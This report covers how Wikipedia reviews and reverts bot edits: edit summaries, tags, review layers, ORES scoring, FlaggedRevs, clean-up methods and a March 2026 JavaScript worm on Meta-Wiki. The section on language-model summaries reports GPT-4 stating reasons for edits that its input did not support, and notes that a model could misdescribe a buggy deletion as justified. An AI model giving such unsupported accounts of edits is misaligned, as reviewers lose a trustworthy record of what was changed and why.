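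One remedy is to make a bot easy to stop. According to Guild Wars Wiki's bot policy, bot edits are hidden by default, and operators must give all users a way to pause a bot within five edits, for example by leaving a message on its discussion page. English Wikipedia's policy only describes such a control as useful in some circumstances. A pause control can limit the damage only after someone has noticed a problem.

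MediaWiki could also use a permanent label in the page history to mark automated edits and a separate, temporary setting to control whether the feed shows an edit. An anti-vandalism bot could then label its reverts as automated without hiding them from the feed, and an administrator could hide a vandal's edits without labelling them as a bot's.

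## What do edit summaries and tags tell a reviewer?

An edit's bot mark disappears after about a month, but its edit summary and change tags stay in the page history. A reviewer who opens the edit years later can read both beside the comparison of the two versions.

### The summary field

The edit summary field holds up to 500 characters. MediaWiki cuts off anything longer when it saves the edit, so a bot's code has to keep summaries within the limit, according to Wikipedia's page on edit summaries. Link markup counts toward the limit and can take up much of the space.

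Nobody can reword an edit summary after saving. Developers don't plan to change this, because MediaWiki would have to keep the original and log every correction. An editor who made a mistake can make a "dummy edit", which changes nothing that readers see, and put the correction in its summary. This is practical for one edit, but an operator who finds a wrong link in the summaries of 10,000 bot edits would need 10,000 dummy edits. The trial is therefore a good time to check the wording.

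Administrators can hide a harmful summary from the public, for instance one that breaks the rules on writing about living people, but they can still read it themselves. If a browser accidentally fills in somebody's home phone number in the summary, a smaller group of volunteers with the "oversight" right can hide it from administrators too.

If an editor leaves the summary field empty, MediaWiki sometimes fills it in, for example when the edit blanks a page or replaces more than 90% of its text. Wikipedia's help page on automatic edit summaries tells reviewers not to treat this wording as evidence of bad faith, since the user didn't type it. When someone edits a single section, MediaWiki also puts the section's title at the start of the summary. Tools that measure how often an editor writes summaries ignore that title.

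### What people and bots have to explain

Editors should explain every edit unless the reason is obvious, either in the summary or on the article's discussion page. Wikipedia's page on edit summaries says that "I made some changes" is no better than an empty field. It also advises against mentioning one change while leaving out another that others may find more important. Editors shouldn't revert a good edit just because it has no summary, though the page acknowledges that busy editors sometimes revert large unexplained changes.

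Wikipedia's bot policy requires bots' edit summaries to be informative but doesn't require them to link to the task's approval page. Under a 2008 draft, according to *Bot policy/Archive 22*, from the policy's talk page, bots doing work that wasn't already widely accepted could have faced an extended trial of about a month, with a link to the request for approval in their summaries.

Reviewers can ask for links anyway, as they did in Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval/Magic links bot* (2017). MediaWiki automatically turned ISBNs and a few other identifiers into "magic links", a feature its developers planned to drop. The operator JJMC89 wanted a bot to replace these magic links with templates. Several other bots had been proposed for the same work, and one participant in the discussion expected about 500,000 edits in all.

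A reviewer checked all 100 trial edits and found no errors, but three people wanted a better edit summary. Legoktm suggested a link to the request for approval or to the discussion behind the change, "in case people are confused". Headbomb also wanted a link for reporting problems. JJMC89 then added links to a help page and to two discussions about the future of magic links, but not to the approval page. The new summary took about 200 characters of code, which display as fewer than 70.

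JJMC89 refused to add a link for reports because the bot's discussion page was the implicit place for them. Experienced editors would know that, but a job of this size also reaches many people who have never dealt with a bot and might not. The group approved the bot without the link.

### Two summaries for one edit

Suppose a bot of this kind changes three ISBNs in an article about a novelist. Its operator could have programmed either of these summaries, both invented here:

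- "Bot: cleanup"
- "Replace 3 ISBN links with templates (*reason*, *approved task*, *report an error*), run 7"

The words in italics are links. If the edit summary is "Bot: cleanup", a reviewer has to open the comparison to see what the bot did, then guess whether the change to the ISBNs was its purpose or a side effect. They can probably reach the operator through the bot's user page, but to check whether the bot was approved to make the edit, they would have to search its old approval requests for a matching task.

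The longer summary gives the edit's purpose. A reviewer who doubts that the bot should change ISBNs inside quotations, for example, can follow the link to the approved task and read what the operator proposed. The reviewer can also check the number of replacements against the comparison. If it shows three new templates and a missing paragraph, the bot has made a mistake, and the reviewer can follow the last link to tell the operator.

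The reviewer will then want to see the other edits from run 7, in case the same bug affected them. But neither Wikipedia's search nor outside search engines cover edit summaries. The reviewer can read through the bot's list of contributions, or use a program that fetches the summaries from MediaWiki and picks out those containing "run 7". This would be easier if the operator had also tagged the run.

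### What tags record

Anyone can filter recent changes or an account's contributions by tag, according to Wikipedia's information page on tags. Administrators can create a tag in advance for a bot to use.

Users can also add this kind of tag to existing edits. MediaWiki accepts up to 50 revisions in one request, or 500 from a bot, so an operator who forgot to tag a run of 100,000 edits could tag them afterwards in 200 requests. MediaWiki's built-in help distinguishes tags that the software defines from those that users may apply by hand. Wikipedia's page on edit summaries states that nobody can add or remove tags manually, which is true only of some tags.

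Software-defined tags often show how someone made an edit, such as on a mobile phone or with VisualEditor, which lets people edit a page roughly as it will appear. MediaWiki also tags edits that blank a page, replace more than 90% of its text or are later reverted. Wikipedia's edit filters can tag edits that match patterns written by trusted volunteers.

Some tools edit under a person's name through OAuth, which lets the person grant access without sharing a password. MediaWiki reserves the tag names for these tools, so users can't create such tags. Rutgers' *Tags*, the tag list of a university wiki, shows 4,526 changes tagged as coming from QuickStatements, a tool for making edits in batches.

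Tags are less permanent than edit summaries. On Wikipedia, administrators can delete a tag with fewer than 5,000 uses unless a software extension defines it. Deletion is irreversible and removes the tag from every edit that had it. A run of 3,000 edits could therefore lose its tag, but each edit's summary would still include "run 7".

### Comparing the evidence

| Evidence | What a reviewer learns | Who controls it | How it can mislead |
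|---|---|---|---|
| Computed difference | Which text changed | MediaWiki computes it from the saved versions | The new text may be false, and the reason for it is missing |
| Edit summary | What the author claims to have done, and perhaps why | The author, or the operator of a bot | It may be vague, incomplete or untrue |
| Software-defined tag | The tool used, or a pattern in the edit | MediaWiki or an extension | It may reveal the tool but not who composed the text, and a suspicious pattern may be harmless |
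| Tag applied by hand | The run or project the edit belongs to | Whoever applies it | Some edits may lack it, or have it by mistake |

An editor chooses what text to save but can't change how MediaWiki compares it with earlier versions. Some tags are also hard to avoid. Suppose someone restores last week's version of an article by copying in the old text and writes "fixed typo" as the summary. MediaWiki can still tag the edit as a "manual revert" because it exactly restores an earlier version of the page. If the person changes one more word, the match is no longer exact and the edit may not be tagged.

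The comparison is the best evidence of what happened to the text, but it may not be enough to judge the edit. If a bot replaces one cited web address with another, the reviewer sees both addresses but still has to open the new page to check whether it supports the sentence in the article.

A bot's summary describes the task more than the individual edit, because the operator usually writes the wording before the run. If a bug makes the bot delete a paragraph, the summary may still be "Replace ISBN links with templates". Reviewers will miss the error unless they also open the comparison and see that it doesn't match the summary.

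### How good people's summaries are

*Edisum* (Šakota, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) examined edit summaries on English Wikipedia and tested whether language models could write them. In August 2023, 46% of edits had no summary. The share was 74% for people editing without an account, 46% for newcomers, 58% for editors with 10 to 1,000 edits and 38% for those with more than 1,000, so it didn't fall steadily with experience.

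Two of the researchers then read 100 edits that had summaries, 25 from each of these four groups, leaving out bot edits and edits connected with reverts. In each range below, the lower figure is the share of summaries that both researchers marked, and the higher figure is the share that at least one marked.

| Judgement | Share of the 100 summaries |
|---|---|
| Describes what changed | 75–86% |
| Explains why | 26–46% |
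| Too vague or misleading | 23–46% |
| Inappropriate | 0–2% |

Most of the misleading summaries were vague or covered only part of the edit, so they were not necessarily dishonest. The range is wide because the two researchers disagreed about 23 of the 100. The share of misleading summaries was 40–64% for people without an account and 12–32% for the most experienced editors. Each group counted equally in the sample, but a small number of editors make a large share of all edits, so the overall figure is probably too high for the average edit with a summary.

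Šakota and colleagues don't measure bots' summaries. They remark that many bots have very good ones, but call this anecdotal and add that bot edits are usually easy to describe.

Šakota and colleagues cite 2008 work by Stvilia and others that described edit summaries as often blank or misleading.

### Summaries written by language models

The two researchers also judged that a language model given only the comparison could describe the change in 96–99% of cases but explain the reason in only 8–28%. One editor, for example, expanded an article's introduction because of feedback in a quality review. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, correctly described the added professional details but didn't mention the review, which wasn't in the text it received.

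Šakota and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, write summaries for about 100,000 edits and used them to train a much smaller model, Edisum. GPT-4 was not a realistic option for Wikipedia, which has few of the graphics processors that large models need and whose principles favour open-source software. Three students picked the best and worst of four summaries for each of 99 edits, without knowing who or what had written them. GPT-4's summaries did best. Edisum's and the human editors' were about equal, with Edisum ranked higher on 22 edits and the editors on 24.

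But their mistakes were very different. One of the researchers classified 50 summaries from each source. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| | Human editors | GPT-4 | Edisum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Account of the change** | | | |
| Correct and complete | 25 | 33 | 18 |
| Left out part of the change | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Vague or unclear | 15 | 2 | 5 |
| Described a different edit, or no change | 2 | 6 | 17 |
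| **Reason for the change** | | | |
| Correct | 26 | 21 | 15 |
| Wrong | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Missing | 23 | 26 | 30 |

The researchers selected these summaries partly by how the students had ranked them, so the counts are not error rates for all edits. The editors' bad summaries were mostly vague or unclear, which a reviewer can often notice without opening the comparison. Most of Edisum's bad summaries described something that hadn't happened, which a reviewer can't tell from the summary alone.

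GPT-4 had instructions to describe only the change, but it gave a reason in 24 of the 50 summaries, and three of the reasons were wrong. In another case, an editor had updated the footballer Romelu Lukaku's entry with the summary "UPD Romelu Lukaku". GPT-4 wrote "Removed incorrect future date for Romelu Lukaku's tenure at Inter." GPT-4's summary is much more informative, but the model had seen only the removed and added sentences, so it had no source showing that the date was incorrect.

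Today's models are much stronger than GPT-4 and would probably describe changes more accurately, but they would still have to guess at any reason that isn't in the text. A summary generated from the comparison also gives the reviewer no independent evidence about the edit. If a faulty bot deletes a paragraph, a model may accurately report the deletion and add that the paragraph was redundant. The operator's fixed wording would have exposed the bug because it wouldn't have matched the deletion.

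A model that makes an edit itself may have the operator's instructions and the sources it used, so its summary can include a real reason for the edit. The summary is still the author's own account, but a reviewer can check it by comparing it with the actual changes and by opening any discussion or source it cites to see whether that supports the edit.

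## Who checks edits once bot edits are filtered out?

A misleading edit summary does little harm if someone compares the page before and after the edit and notices that the summary is wrong. English Wikipedia has several kinds of review that may prompt this check, but most begin after the edit is public. Halfaker and Geiger (2020), in *ORES*, a paper on a machine-learning service for judging edits, put the number of edits to English Wikipedia at about 142,000 a day, or roughly 100 a minute. These edits go live without anyone reviewing them first.

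### From the edit filter to the reader

Edit filters are the first check, because they can act before MediaWiki saves an edit. *Challenges in restructuring community-based moderation* (Tran, Take and colleagues, 2024) describes them as basic rules that can block an edit, warn the user or tag the edit for later review. For example, a filter might stop a new account from blanking a long article.

Anti-vandalism bots check the remaining edits. In an example from reframetech, the user Cct07 adds an angry comment to an article about a housing programme. ClueBot NG removes it and, because this is the user's third act of vandalism, reports the account so that an administrator can block it. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2012), a study of why new editors were leaving Wikipedia, reports that by mid-2012 the bot was reverting more than 40,000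 acts of vandalism a month, with a median delay of five seconds. It adds that fully automatic programs can catch only the most blatant cases.

People who patrol recent changes look for the rest. Many use semi-automated tools. Huggle, a separate program, shows suspected vandalism with the comparison already open, and the user accepts or rejects each edit with one click. Twinkle adds buttons to Wikipedia's own pages, such as one that removes all of an editor's latest changes to an article and sends a ready-made warning.

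Watchlists bring in people who know the subject and may recognise a wrong date that looks normal to a patroller. But nobody assigns pages to editors, so coverage depends on what people happen to follow. Halfaker and Geiger report that English Wikipedia averaged 66,000 monthly active editors in 2019. For each of today's 7.2 million articles to have one watcher from a group of that size, every editor would have to follow about 110 articles that nobody else followed. In practice, interests overlap, and popular articles attract many watchers while obscure ones may have none. A page's watcher count can also overstate how many people check it, since people who have left Wikipedia don't read their watchlists.

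After that, an error stays until a reader or a passing editor spots it. A false biography of the American journalist John Seigenthaler remained on Wikipedia for 132 days, according to the literature review in *Timely Quality Problem Resolution in Peer-Production Systems* by Mindel, Aaltonen and colleagues.

### What a bot edit skips

A bot edit with the bot mark misses much of this review. The table assumes the default settings for recent changes.

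| Layer | When it acts | Does it cover a marked bot edit? |
|---|---|---|
| Edit filters | Before saving | Yes, unless the author of a filter exempts bots |
| Anti-vandalism bots | Within seconds | Probably of little use, since few bugs look like vandalism |
| Recent changes patrol | Mostly soon after saving | No, because the feed hides the edit |
| Watchlists | When the watcher next looks | Yes, unless the watcher hides bot edits |
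| Readers and later editors | At any time | Yes |

None of the bot group's eight default rights exempts an account from edit filters. But filters only catch patterns that somebody has thought of in advance, so they may miss a bot that puts the wrong ISBN into a citation. After approval, the main protection therefore comes from editors' watchlists, readers who happen to notice an error, and the operator's own checks.

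That may be enough to catch a bug that damages many pages, because one report can lead to a block and a clean-up of the whole run. Suppose that each damaged page has an independent one in 1,000 chance that somebody recognises the error and reports it. If a bot damages 10,000 pages, the chance that nobody reports it is about 0.005%. If it damages only 100 pages, that chance is about 90%.

These small bugs are also the ones a trial is most likely to miss. Obscure articles make this worse because people are probably less likely to report a bug on each page.

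### ClueBot NG's four outages

ClueBot NG went down four times in the first half of 2011, for days to weeks at a time. In *When the Levee Breaks*, Geiger and Halfaker (2013) used these outages as natural experiments, comparing how Wikipedia dealt with bad edits with and without the bot. In a blog post of the same name, Geiger presents the study as a test of his earlier claim that bots are critical to Wikipedia's operation.

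Researchers measured the time to revert, which runs from when someone saves an edit until another edit restores the page to its previous state. They also compared reverts by bots, people using tools and people working without them. Bots were the fastest and made the vast majority of their reverts within a minute, according to The Signpost's *Recent research* (2013), a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper.

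During ClueBot NG's outages, the median time to revert nearly doubled. No other tool was available to do the same early work. People and other programs at first reverted a significantly smaller share of the edits made in these periods, but they eventually reverted about the same proportion as when ClueBot NG was running.

The doubled median understates the delay for edits that ClueBot NG would have caught, because it covers all reverts, including those that people would have made anyway, presumably about as quickly as before. For an edit that the bot would have removed in five seconds, even a ten-minute wait is 120 times as long, and everyone who opens the article in that time sees the vandalism. At the 2012 rate of 40,000 reverts a month, a week without the bot leaves about 9,000 such edits for others to find.

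Time to revert also can't be measured for an edit that nobody reverts, so undiscovered vandalism looks the same in the data as a good edit. The similar proportions of edits eventually reverted suggest that little extra vandalism escaped because of the outages, but they don't measure subtle damage that both the bot and people would have missed.

Wikipedia could therefore manage without ClueBot NG, but vandalism would be reverted more slowly and volunteers would have more work. That is fairly reassuring about the encyclopedia's text. The arrangements for running the bot are less reassuring, because an outage of weeks means that nobody able to restart or replace it did so in that time. Wikipedia's *User:ClueBot NG* lists two people as its team, one for the detection engine and one for the code that connects it to Wikipedia. The bot now runs on Toolforge, so it doesn't depend on a volunteer's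 own server, but somebody still has to maintain the program.

Stopping the bot is much easier than replacing it. Any administrator can turn it off by changing a wiki page to "False".

The outages were also unusually visible. Vandalism that would normally disappear in seconds stayed on the page, and patrollers could see it in their feeds. If a bot that repairs citations started to damage them, the problem would be harder to notice, because its edits would still look like routine maintenance and recent changes hides them by default.

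### Ranking edits for review

Patrollers can't read 100 edits a minute, so they need a way to choose which ones to check. ORES, the Objective Revision Evaluation Service, gives each edit a score from 0 to 1 for the predicted probability that it is damaging. By 2020 it had 110 models for 44 languages, according to Halfaker and Geiger. Some of these predict the quality of an article or whether an edit was made in good faith.

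The model for damage combines many small decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no tests on features of the edit. It is trained on edits that volunteers have labelled by hand and on edits by established editors, which the developers assume to be fine. Although the volunteers can't see who made an edit when they label it, the model is biased against people without an account.

MediaWiki can show the scores as coloured highlights in recent changes and watchlists. Yellow means "maybe damaging", orange "likely damaging" and red "very likely damaging". The thresholds are somewhat arbitrary. A lower threshold catches more bad edits but also highlights more good ones.

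TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2020) used these thresholds in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* to measure how much the highlights influence patrollers. They studied 23 language editions from January 2019 to March 2020 and compared edits whose scores were within 0.03 of a threshold. An edit just above a threshold is hardly worse than one just below it, so if reverts jump at the threshold, the highlight is probably the cause. They counted reverts within 48 hours and ignored edits that people undid themselves.

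The percentages below are their estimates for English Wikipedia. They fitted the groups separately, so the rows for all editors aren't exact averages of the other rows.

| Threshold | Editors | Reverted just below it | Reverted just above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging | All | 5.5–5.8% | 16.8–17.7% |
| Maybe damaging | Without an account | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| Maybe damaging | With an account | 4.6% | 14.3% |
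| Likely damaging | All | 24.3–25.8% | 46.1–48.7% |
| Likely damaging | Without an account | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| Likely damaging | With an account | 15.5% | 44.5% |
| Very likely damaging | All | 72.1–73.5% | 79.5–81% |

A yellow highlight about triples the chance that somebody reverts an edit. This is odd, because MediaWiki shows only orange and red by default. Many patrollers may have turned yellow on, or other tools may act at the same score. TeBlunthuis and colleagues considered the second possibility and thought it unlikely to explain much, except at the highest threshold. On some wikis, bots automatically revert edits that cross that one. (PatruBOT, on Spanish Wikipedia, also used ORES scores to revert edits.)

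Without highlights, patrollers reverted edits by people without an account much more often than similarly scored edits by registered editors. The highlights narrowed that gap, mainly by drawing attention to bad edits from registered editors. At the orange threshold, the gap shrank from 18 percentage points to about 6.

The result was different for registered editors without a user page, who are often new. A yellow highlight raised their revert rate from 5.6% to 18.1%, compared with a rise from 4.0% to 7.4% for those with a user page. The software shows an editor's name in red if they have no user page, and patrollers may take a red name and a highlight together as a sign of trouble.

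The extra reverts would be a problem if patrollers were simply relying on the score. To test this, TeBlunthuis and colleagues measured how often a third editor undid a revert, which suggests that the original edit was acceptable. For edits by people without an account, an orange highlight slightly reduced the share of reverts that were undone, from 3.1% to 2.8%. They found no clear change for editors without a user page. The test probably misses many unfair reverts, because a third editor has to notice them, but it gives no sign that the highlights made patrollers more careless.

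TeBlunthuis and colleagues excluded bot edits, so they didn't test what happens when the feed hides an edit. But if a coloured dot can triple the revert rate of nearly identical edits, many doubtful edits must survive because nobody looks at them closely. Hiding edits from the default feed therefore very likely affects how many errors people find.

In 2023, when ORES was still a main tool for evaluating changes, *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* described a newer model for scoring edits in many languages. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (2025) applies language models to Wikidata, where bots make most of the edits, to predict which changes people will revert. Its researchers warn of over-reliance on automated detection and of worse performance in underrepresented languages. They also warn that vandals could use the public code and data to design edits that escape detection.

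If people rarely see bot edits, they will rarely revert them, and the data used to train a model that predicts reverts will contain few bot edits labelled as bad. The model may then rate bot edits as safe even though few people have checked them.

### The cost to newcomers

Fast review can also drive away people Wikipedia needs. The number of active editors on English Wikipedia peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and then declined. To see whether newcomers had become worse, Halfaker and colleagues randomly sampled 100 from each half-year from 2001 to 2011. Raters who didn't know the dates used the newcomers' first editing sessions to sort them into four groups: vandals, people doing damage for fun, people trying but not yet productive, and valuable contributors.

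Halfaker and colleagues called the last two groups "desirable newcomers". Their share fell from 92% in early 2005 to 80% a year later, then stayed fairly steady. But between the first half of 2006 and the first half of 2007, the share of them who had an edit reverted in their first session rose from 6.1% to 18.2%, and the share still editing at least two months later fell from 25.6% to 11.7%.

In a statistical model of desirable newcomers, having an edit reverted in the first session was associated with about 40% lower odds of staying, after accounting for the year, the number of edits and some other factors. If the revert came from a bot or a semi-automated tool, the estimated odds were almost 90% lower still, but this extra reduction is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 3% to nearly 99%. In a sample of 100,000 newcomers of all kinds, the extra reduction was about 50% and much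 more certain, but that sample includes vandals as well as desirable newcomers.

This is decent evidence that rejection discourages good newcomers, and weaker evidence that automation makes the discouragement worse. The raters put clumsy and excellent newcomers together in the "desirable" group. People may have used tools mainly on the clumsier edits, and the newcomers who made them might have been more likely to leave anyway.

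People using tools such as Huggle, not bots, made most of the tool-based reverts of newcomers. Halfaker and colleagues explain that bot developers had to be more careful after early controversies over how bots treated registered editors.

When a newcomer tried to discuss a revert on the article's discussion page, the reply rate varied greatly by tool. People who had reverted by hand replied 56% of the time in 2010. Twinkle users replied 53% of the time on average, and Huggle users only 7%. The major bots couldn't reply, yet 918 registered newcomers had made 2,250 attempts to start a discussion after an automated revert. Twinkle's rate suggests that a tool can save work without making its users much less likely to reply. Huggle users may have moved on to the next edit in the queue.

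ORES was partly a response to these findings. It scores damage and good faith separately, so a tool can distinguish a newcomer who has broken a table by accident from someone adding insults, and offer the newcomer help. But Halfaker and Geiger wrote in 2020 that the quality-control processes had changed little, despite more concern for newcomers.

Closer scrutiny of bot edits takes reviewers' time and may try an operator's patience, but it doesn't discourage new volunteers the way reverting a newcomer's edits can.

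### Review before publication

Wikipedia could also have people check edits before readers see them, using MediaWiki software called Flagged Revisions (FlaggedRevs), which is unrelated to the bot flag. If a person without an account changes the population of a town, MediaWiki saves the edit, but readers continue to see the last approved version by default. A trusted user compares the new version with the approved one and either approves the edit or reverts it.

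German Wikipedia introduced the system in 2008. After a year's trial, 905 members voted to keep it and 362 voted against, with 33 abstentions. It spread to 25 language editions, and English Wikipedia has a scaled-back form called Pending Changes. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's founder, wanted it everywhere. But editors still worried that it would harm their communities' growth, and in 2017 the Wikimedia Foundation stopped introducing it on new wikis. The foundation later decided only to maintain the existing code.

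An earlier statistical study by Tran and others found that FlaggedRevs substantially reduced the vandalism that readers could see, and found little evidence that it harmed editing activity or reduced the number of newcomers who stayed. Tran and colleagues later analysed 67 documents from discussions about the system and interviewed seven administrators and moderators to find out why it had nevertheless lost support. They conclude that a system can perform well by its measures and still conflict with a community's norms, policies and ways of rewarding work. The relationship between the foundation and the self-governing wikis also made it harder to assess the system and pay for its upkeep.

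FlaggedRevs also turns a shortage of reviewers into a backlog. Suppose a fifth of the 142,000 daily edits to English Wikipedia needed approval and each took 30 seconds to check. Reviewers would have to spend a combined 237 hours or so on them every day. If they checked only 95% of these edits, about 1,400 would be left over each day, and more than 42,000 after a month. Good corrections would wait in the same queue as vandalism. When edits go live immediately, a shortage of reviewers leaves more errors visible but doesn't delay good edits.

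Even this system may not cover bots. Each wiki can choose whose edits need review and whose are approved automatically, so a wiki that trusts its bots can let their edits go straight to readers. It has a strong reason to do so, since a single bot making twenty edits a minute could add 28,800 a day to the queue. Reviewers could instead check a random sample of a bot's edits and hold back the rest of the run only if they found a problem.

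### How long bots' errors last

The studies of ClueBot NG's outages and of ORES highlights don't show how often or how quickly people notice a flagged bot's errors, which is what matters most for the bot flag. The outage study measures how quickly Wikipedia removes bad edits in general, most of which probably come from people. Vandalism is also easier to recognise than a plausible but wrong change by an approved bot.

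The time that bots take to revert one another provides some indirect evidence. In a summary of research on conflicts between bots, the Oxford Internet Institute reports that the first such revert came a month later on average. But a bot might revert an edit only when its own work brings it to that page. The delay doesn't show when a person first noticed a problem, or whether the original edit was wrong.

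Complaints to operators would be a better place to start. A researcher could take each confirmed bug, find the first bad edit in the bot's contributions, and measure the time until the first report. This would show how quickly people report the errors they find, but it would leave out errors that nobody reports.

To estimate how many bot edits are bad, somebody would have to check a random sample of old ones, including edits that nobody had questioned. This would take a lot of work if errors are rare. At an error rate of one in 1,000, the 11 million bot edits to English Wikipedia in 2025 would include about 11,000 bad ones, but a reviewer would have to check 10,000 edits to find about ten of them.

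## How are bad automated edits undone?

The first step in undoing a bot's bad edits is to stop the bot. Otherwise it can damage pages faster than people can repair them, and it may repeat its mistakes on repaired pages.

### Stopping the bot

Under Wikipedia's bot policy, an editor who notices a minor fault should write to the operator. If the fault is serious, or the operator doesn't answer and the bot keeps running, the editor should first try the stop button on the bot's user page, if there is one, and then talk to the operator. If there is no button, or the matter is urgent, the editor asks on the administrators' noticeboard for the bot to be blocked, and must tell the operator about the request.

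A stop button often works through an ordinary wiki page. The bot reads the page as it runs and stops if somebody has changed the text, as ClueBot NG does. Operators can protect the page so that vandals can't turn the bot off. A stop button may cover only one task, which is useful for a bot like Addbot that has dozens of tasks.

Martin wrote in 2010 that every bot had an emergency shut-down button, which its user page had to display prominently. According to the bot policy, many bots have one, but some may not. Changing a stop page also won't stop a faulty bot if the operator never programmed it to check the page, or if the bug affects that check.

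A block works whatever the bot's program does, because MediaWiki itself rejects the account's next edit. Administrators may block a bot that has no approval, goes beyond its approved task or edits while logged out. For a bot that seems to be working outside its approval, the policy recommends a "soft" block with no end date. This stops the bot's account but lets the operator keep editing from their own, so they can answer questions and help with repairs. Formally withdrawing a bot's approval is a separate step that requires a discussion.

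### Undoing the edits

A revert adds a new revision to the page history and erases nothing. For example, a faulty bot might change "opened in 1932" to "opened in 1392" in an article about a bridge. An editor can click "undo" beside the bot's edit in the page history, and MediaWiki prepares a text without that change for the editor to save. The article then reads as it did before, but its history has two more entries, the bot's edit and the revert. Anyone can still open the version with the wrong year, and if the editor was mistaken, someone can undo the revert.

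Suppose another editor had added a paragraph about tolls before anyone noticed the wrong year. Undo would still restore 1932 and keep the new paragraph, because the two edits changed different parts of the text. But if that editor had rewritten the bot's sentence as "Opened in 1392, the bridge replaced a ferry", the text would no longer match what the bot had saved. MediaWiki can't determine which of the later words to keep, so it reports a conflict and somebody has to correct the year by hand.

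The editor could instead open the version from before the bot's edit and save it again. This works even after a conflict, but it discards everything people have added since, including the paragraph about tolls. It is most useful after a string of bad edits that contain nothing worth keeping.

Rollback, the one-click removal of an account's latest edits to a page, is faster. Martin lists it among the rights administrators can grant to other users. It works only if the account made the most recent edit, so another editor's later paragraph about tolls would prevent it. Rollback can also remove good edits. If the bot had correctly repaired a link the day before, and nobody else had edited in between, rollback would remove that repair along with the wrong year.

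To undo a long run of bad edits, an experienced editor can use a script that goes through the bot's contributions and rolls back each page where the bot was the last to edit. The limits of ordinary rollback still apply to each page, and nobody checks the pages individually. Because mass rollback is itself a large automated job, choosing the wrong account or dates can do about as much damage as the original bug.

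None of these methods works on a page that the bot created, because it has no earlier version to restore, so an administrator has to delete it. *"Вікіпедію" більше не можна редагувати через атаку шкідливого російського скрипта*, an article on the Ukrainian news site 24tv.ua, describes Special:Nuke, a MediaWiki tool that lets moderators quickly delete many recently created spam pages. Deletion hides a page and its history from the public, but administrators can restore both. Deleting a page also removes any improvements people have made since the bot created it. Deleting all of rambot's articles, for example, would have removed the text people had added about Newton, Massachusetts.

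Some bad bot edits are best left in place. If a bot makes cosmetic changes without permission, reverting them is also a cosmetic change and adds a second pointless entry to the watchlists of people following the page. The bot policy therefore advises people to report such edits to the bot's operator rather than revert them, provided the changes would have been acceptable as part of a larger edit.

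### How long a clean-up takes

A hypothetical faulty bot that saves one edit every ten seconds, each on a different page, would make 2,880 bad edits in eight hours. Its rate of six edits a minute would be well below the usual limit of twenty. If a person needed one minute to undo each edit, the repair would take 48 hours, six times as long as the bot ran.

If other people have edited 5% of the pages since, mass rollback can undo the bad edits on 2,736 of them and leaves 144 for a person to repair. The table allows five minutes for each of those, because somebody has to read the later changes and decide what to keep.

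| Pages edited since | Mass rollback repairs | Left for a person | Time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,736 | 144 | 12 hours |
| 20% | 2,304 | 576 | 48 hours |
| 50% | 1,440 | 1,440 | 120 hours |

Once people have edited a fifth of the pages, the remaining work takes as long as the simple one-minute reverts would have taken at the start. Slow discovery therefore adds to the cleanup, because the bot makes more bad edits before anyone stops it and fewer of them are easy to reverse. If somebody had stopped this bot after ten minutes, it would have made 60 bad edits, which one person could have undone in an hour.

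The calculation also assumes that every edit was bad. If the bug affected only one page in ten, rolling back the whole run would remove 2,592 good edits along with 288 bad ones. For routine work this may still be easiest, since the operator can fix the program and run it again.

A repair program is sometimes better than a revert. If a bot always made the same recognisable mistake, its operator can write a program to find and correct it, even on many pages that others have edited since. Operators should do much of this work, since they are responsible for the damage their bots cause. If the operator has disappeared, as Yapperbot's has, other volunteers have to do it.

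### The Meta-Wiki script of March 2026

On 5 March 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation closed all its wikis to editing because a script was vandalising Meta-Wiki. The script ran in people's browsers and edited through their accounts rather than as an approved bot, so it had no operator to contact and no stop page.

Many editors use small JavaScript programs, called user scripts, to add buttons or change how the site looks. The Signpost's *Single-page Edition* (2026) explains that code on each user's common.js page runs whenever they open a page while logged in. Code on MediaWiki:Common.js runs for everyone who visits the wiki, and only fifteen "interface administrators" on English Wikipedia have the right to edit it.

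Foundation staff set off the malicious script while reviewing the security of user scripts. According to a participant in Wikimedia Phabricator's *The wikis are currently read-only*, a staff member made about 30 edits to his own settings, each loading about 200 of other people's scripts. His account had extensive powers across the wikis. The malicious script had been on Russian Wikipedia since 2024, and participants traced it to attacks on two other Russian-language wikis in 2023.

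The Russian technology site CNews reports in *Самораспространяющийся JavaScript-червь изуродовал «Википедию»* (2026) that the script tried to rewrite the common.js page of the person whose browser was running it and, if that person had the right to edit it, the page that runs for everyone. Other people's browsers could then pick up the code and repeat the process. The script also edited random pages and, according to 24tv.ua, deleted others using Special:Nuke, a tool for cleaning up after vandals. The edit summaries were in Russian and meant "Closing the project".

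Parkinsond's *Wikipedia hit by self-propagating JavaScript worm that vandalized pages*, a thread on a security forum, includes the Foundation's statement that the code was active for 23 minutes and caused page deletions on Meta-Wiki. The Foundation gave no number of pages. VPNCentral's *Wikipedia briefly locked editing after malicious JavaScript worm vandalized Meta-Wiki* reports an estimate by the security news site BleepingComputer that the script modified about 3,996 pages and replaced the common.js pages of about 85 users. If that estimate is right and all the changes fell within the 23 minutes, the script changed about 174 pages a minute, nearly nine times the usual limit for a bot.

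According to CNews, the Foundation said that the vandalism affected only Meta-Wiki and changed nothing on the language editions of Wikipedia. Some early reports had described vandalism on several wikis.

The Foundation made all its wikis read-only and turned off all user scripts, because blocking a single account would not have stopped the script from running in other people's browsers. One editor on Phabricator reported being unable to edit from 15:32 UTC. Pingoru's *Wikimedia incident* (2026), a copy of Wikimedia's public status log, shows editing available again at 17:09 and most user scripts restored by 00:05. By these times, editing was unavailable for at least 97 minutes, which fits the "about 2 hours" in the Foundation's statement.

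During the closure, people watching Meta-Wiki's recent changes could see staff reverting the script's edits by hand while compromised accounts were still posting its message, according to The Signpost. Staff reverted the bad edits and restored the deleted pages, so nobody lost an edit they had already saved. Restoring an older copy of the whole database would have removed the vandalism quickly, but also every good edit made since the copy. The Foundation believed there was no permanent damage. It didn't say in its statement how long the repairs took, but CNews reported that they were still going on the next day.

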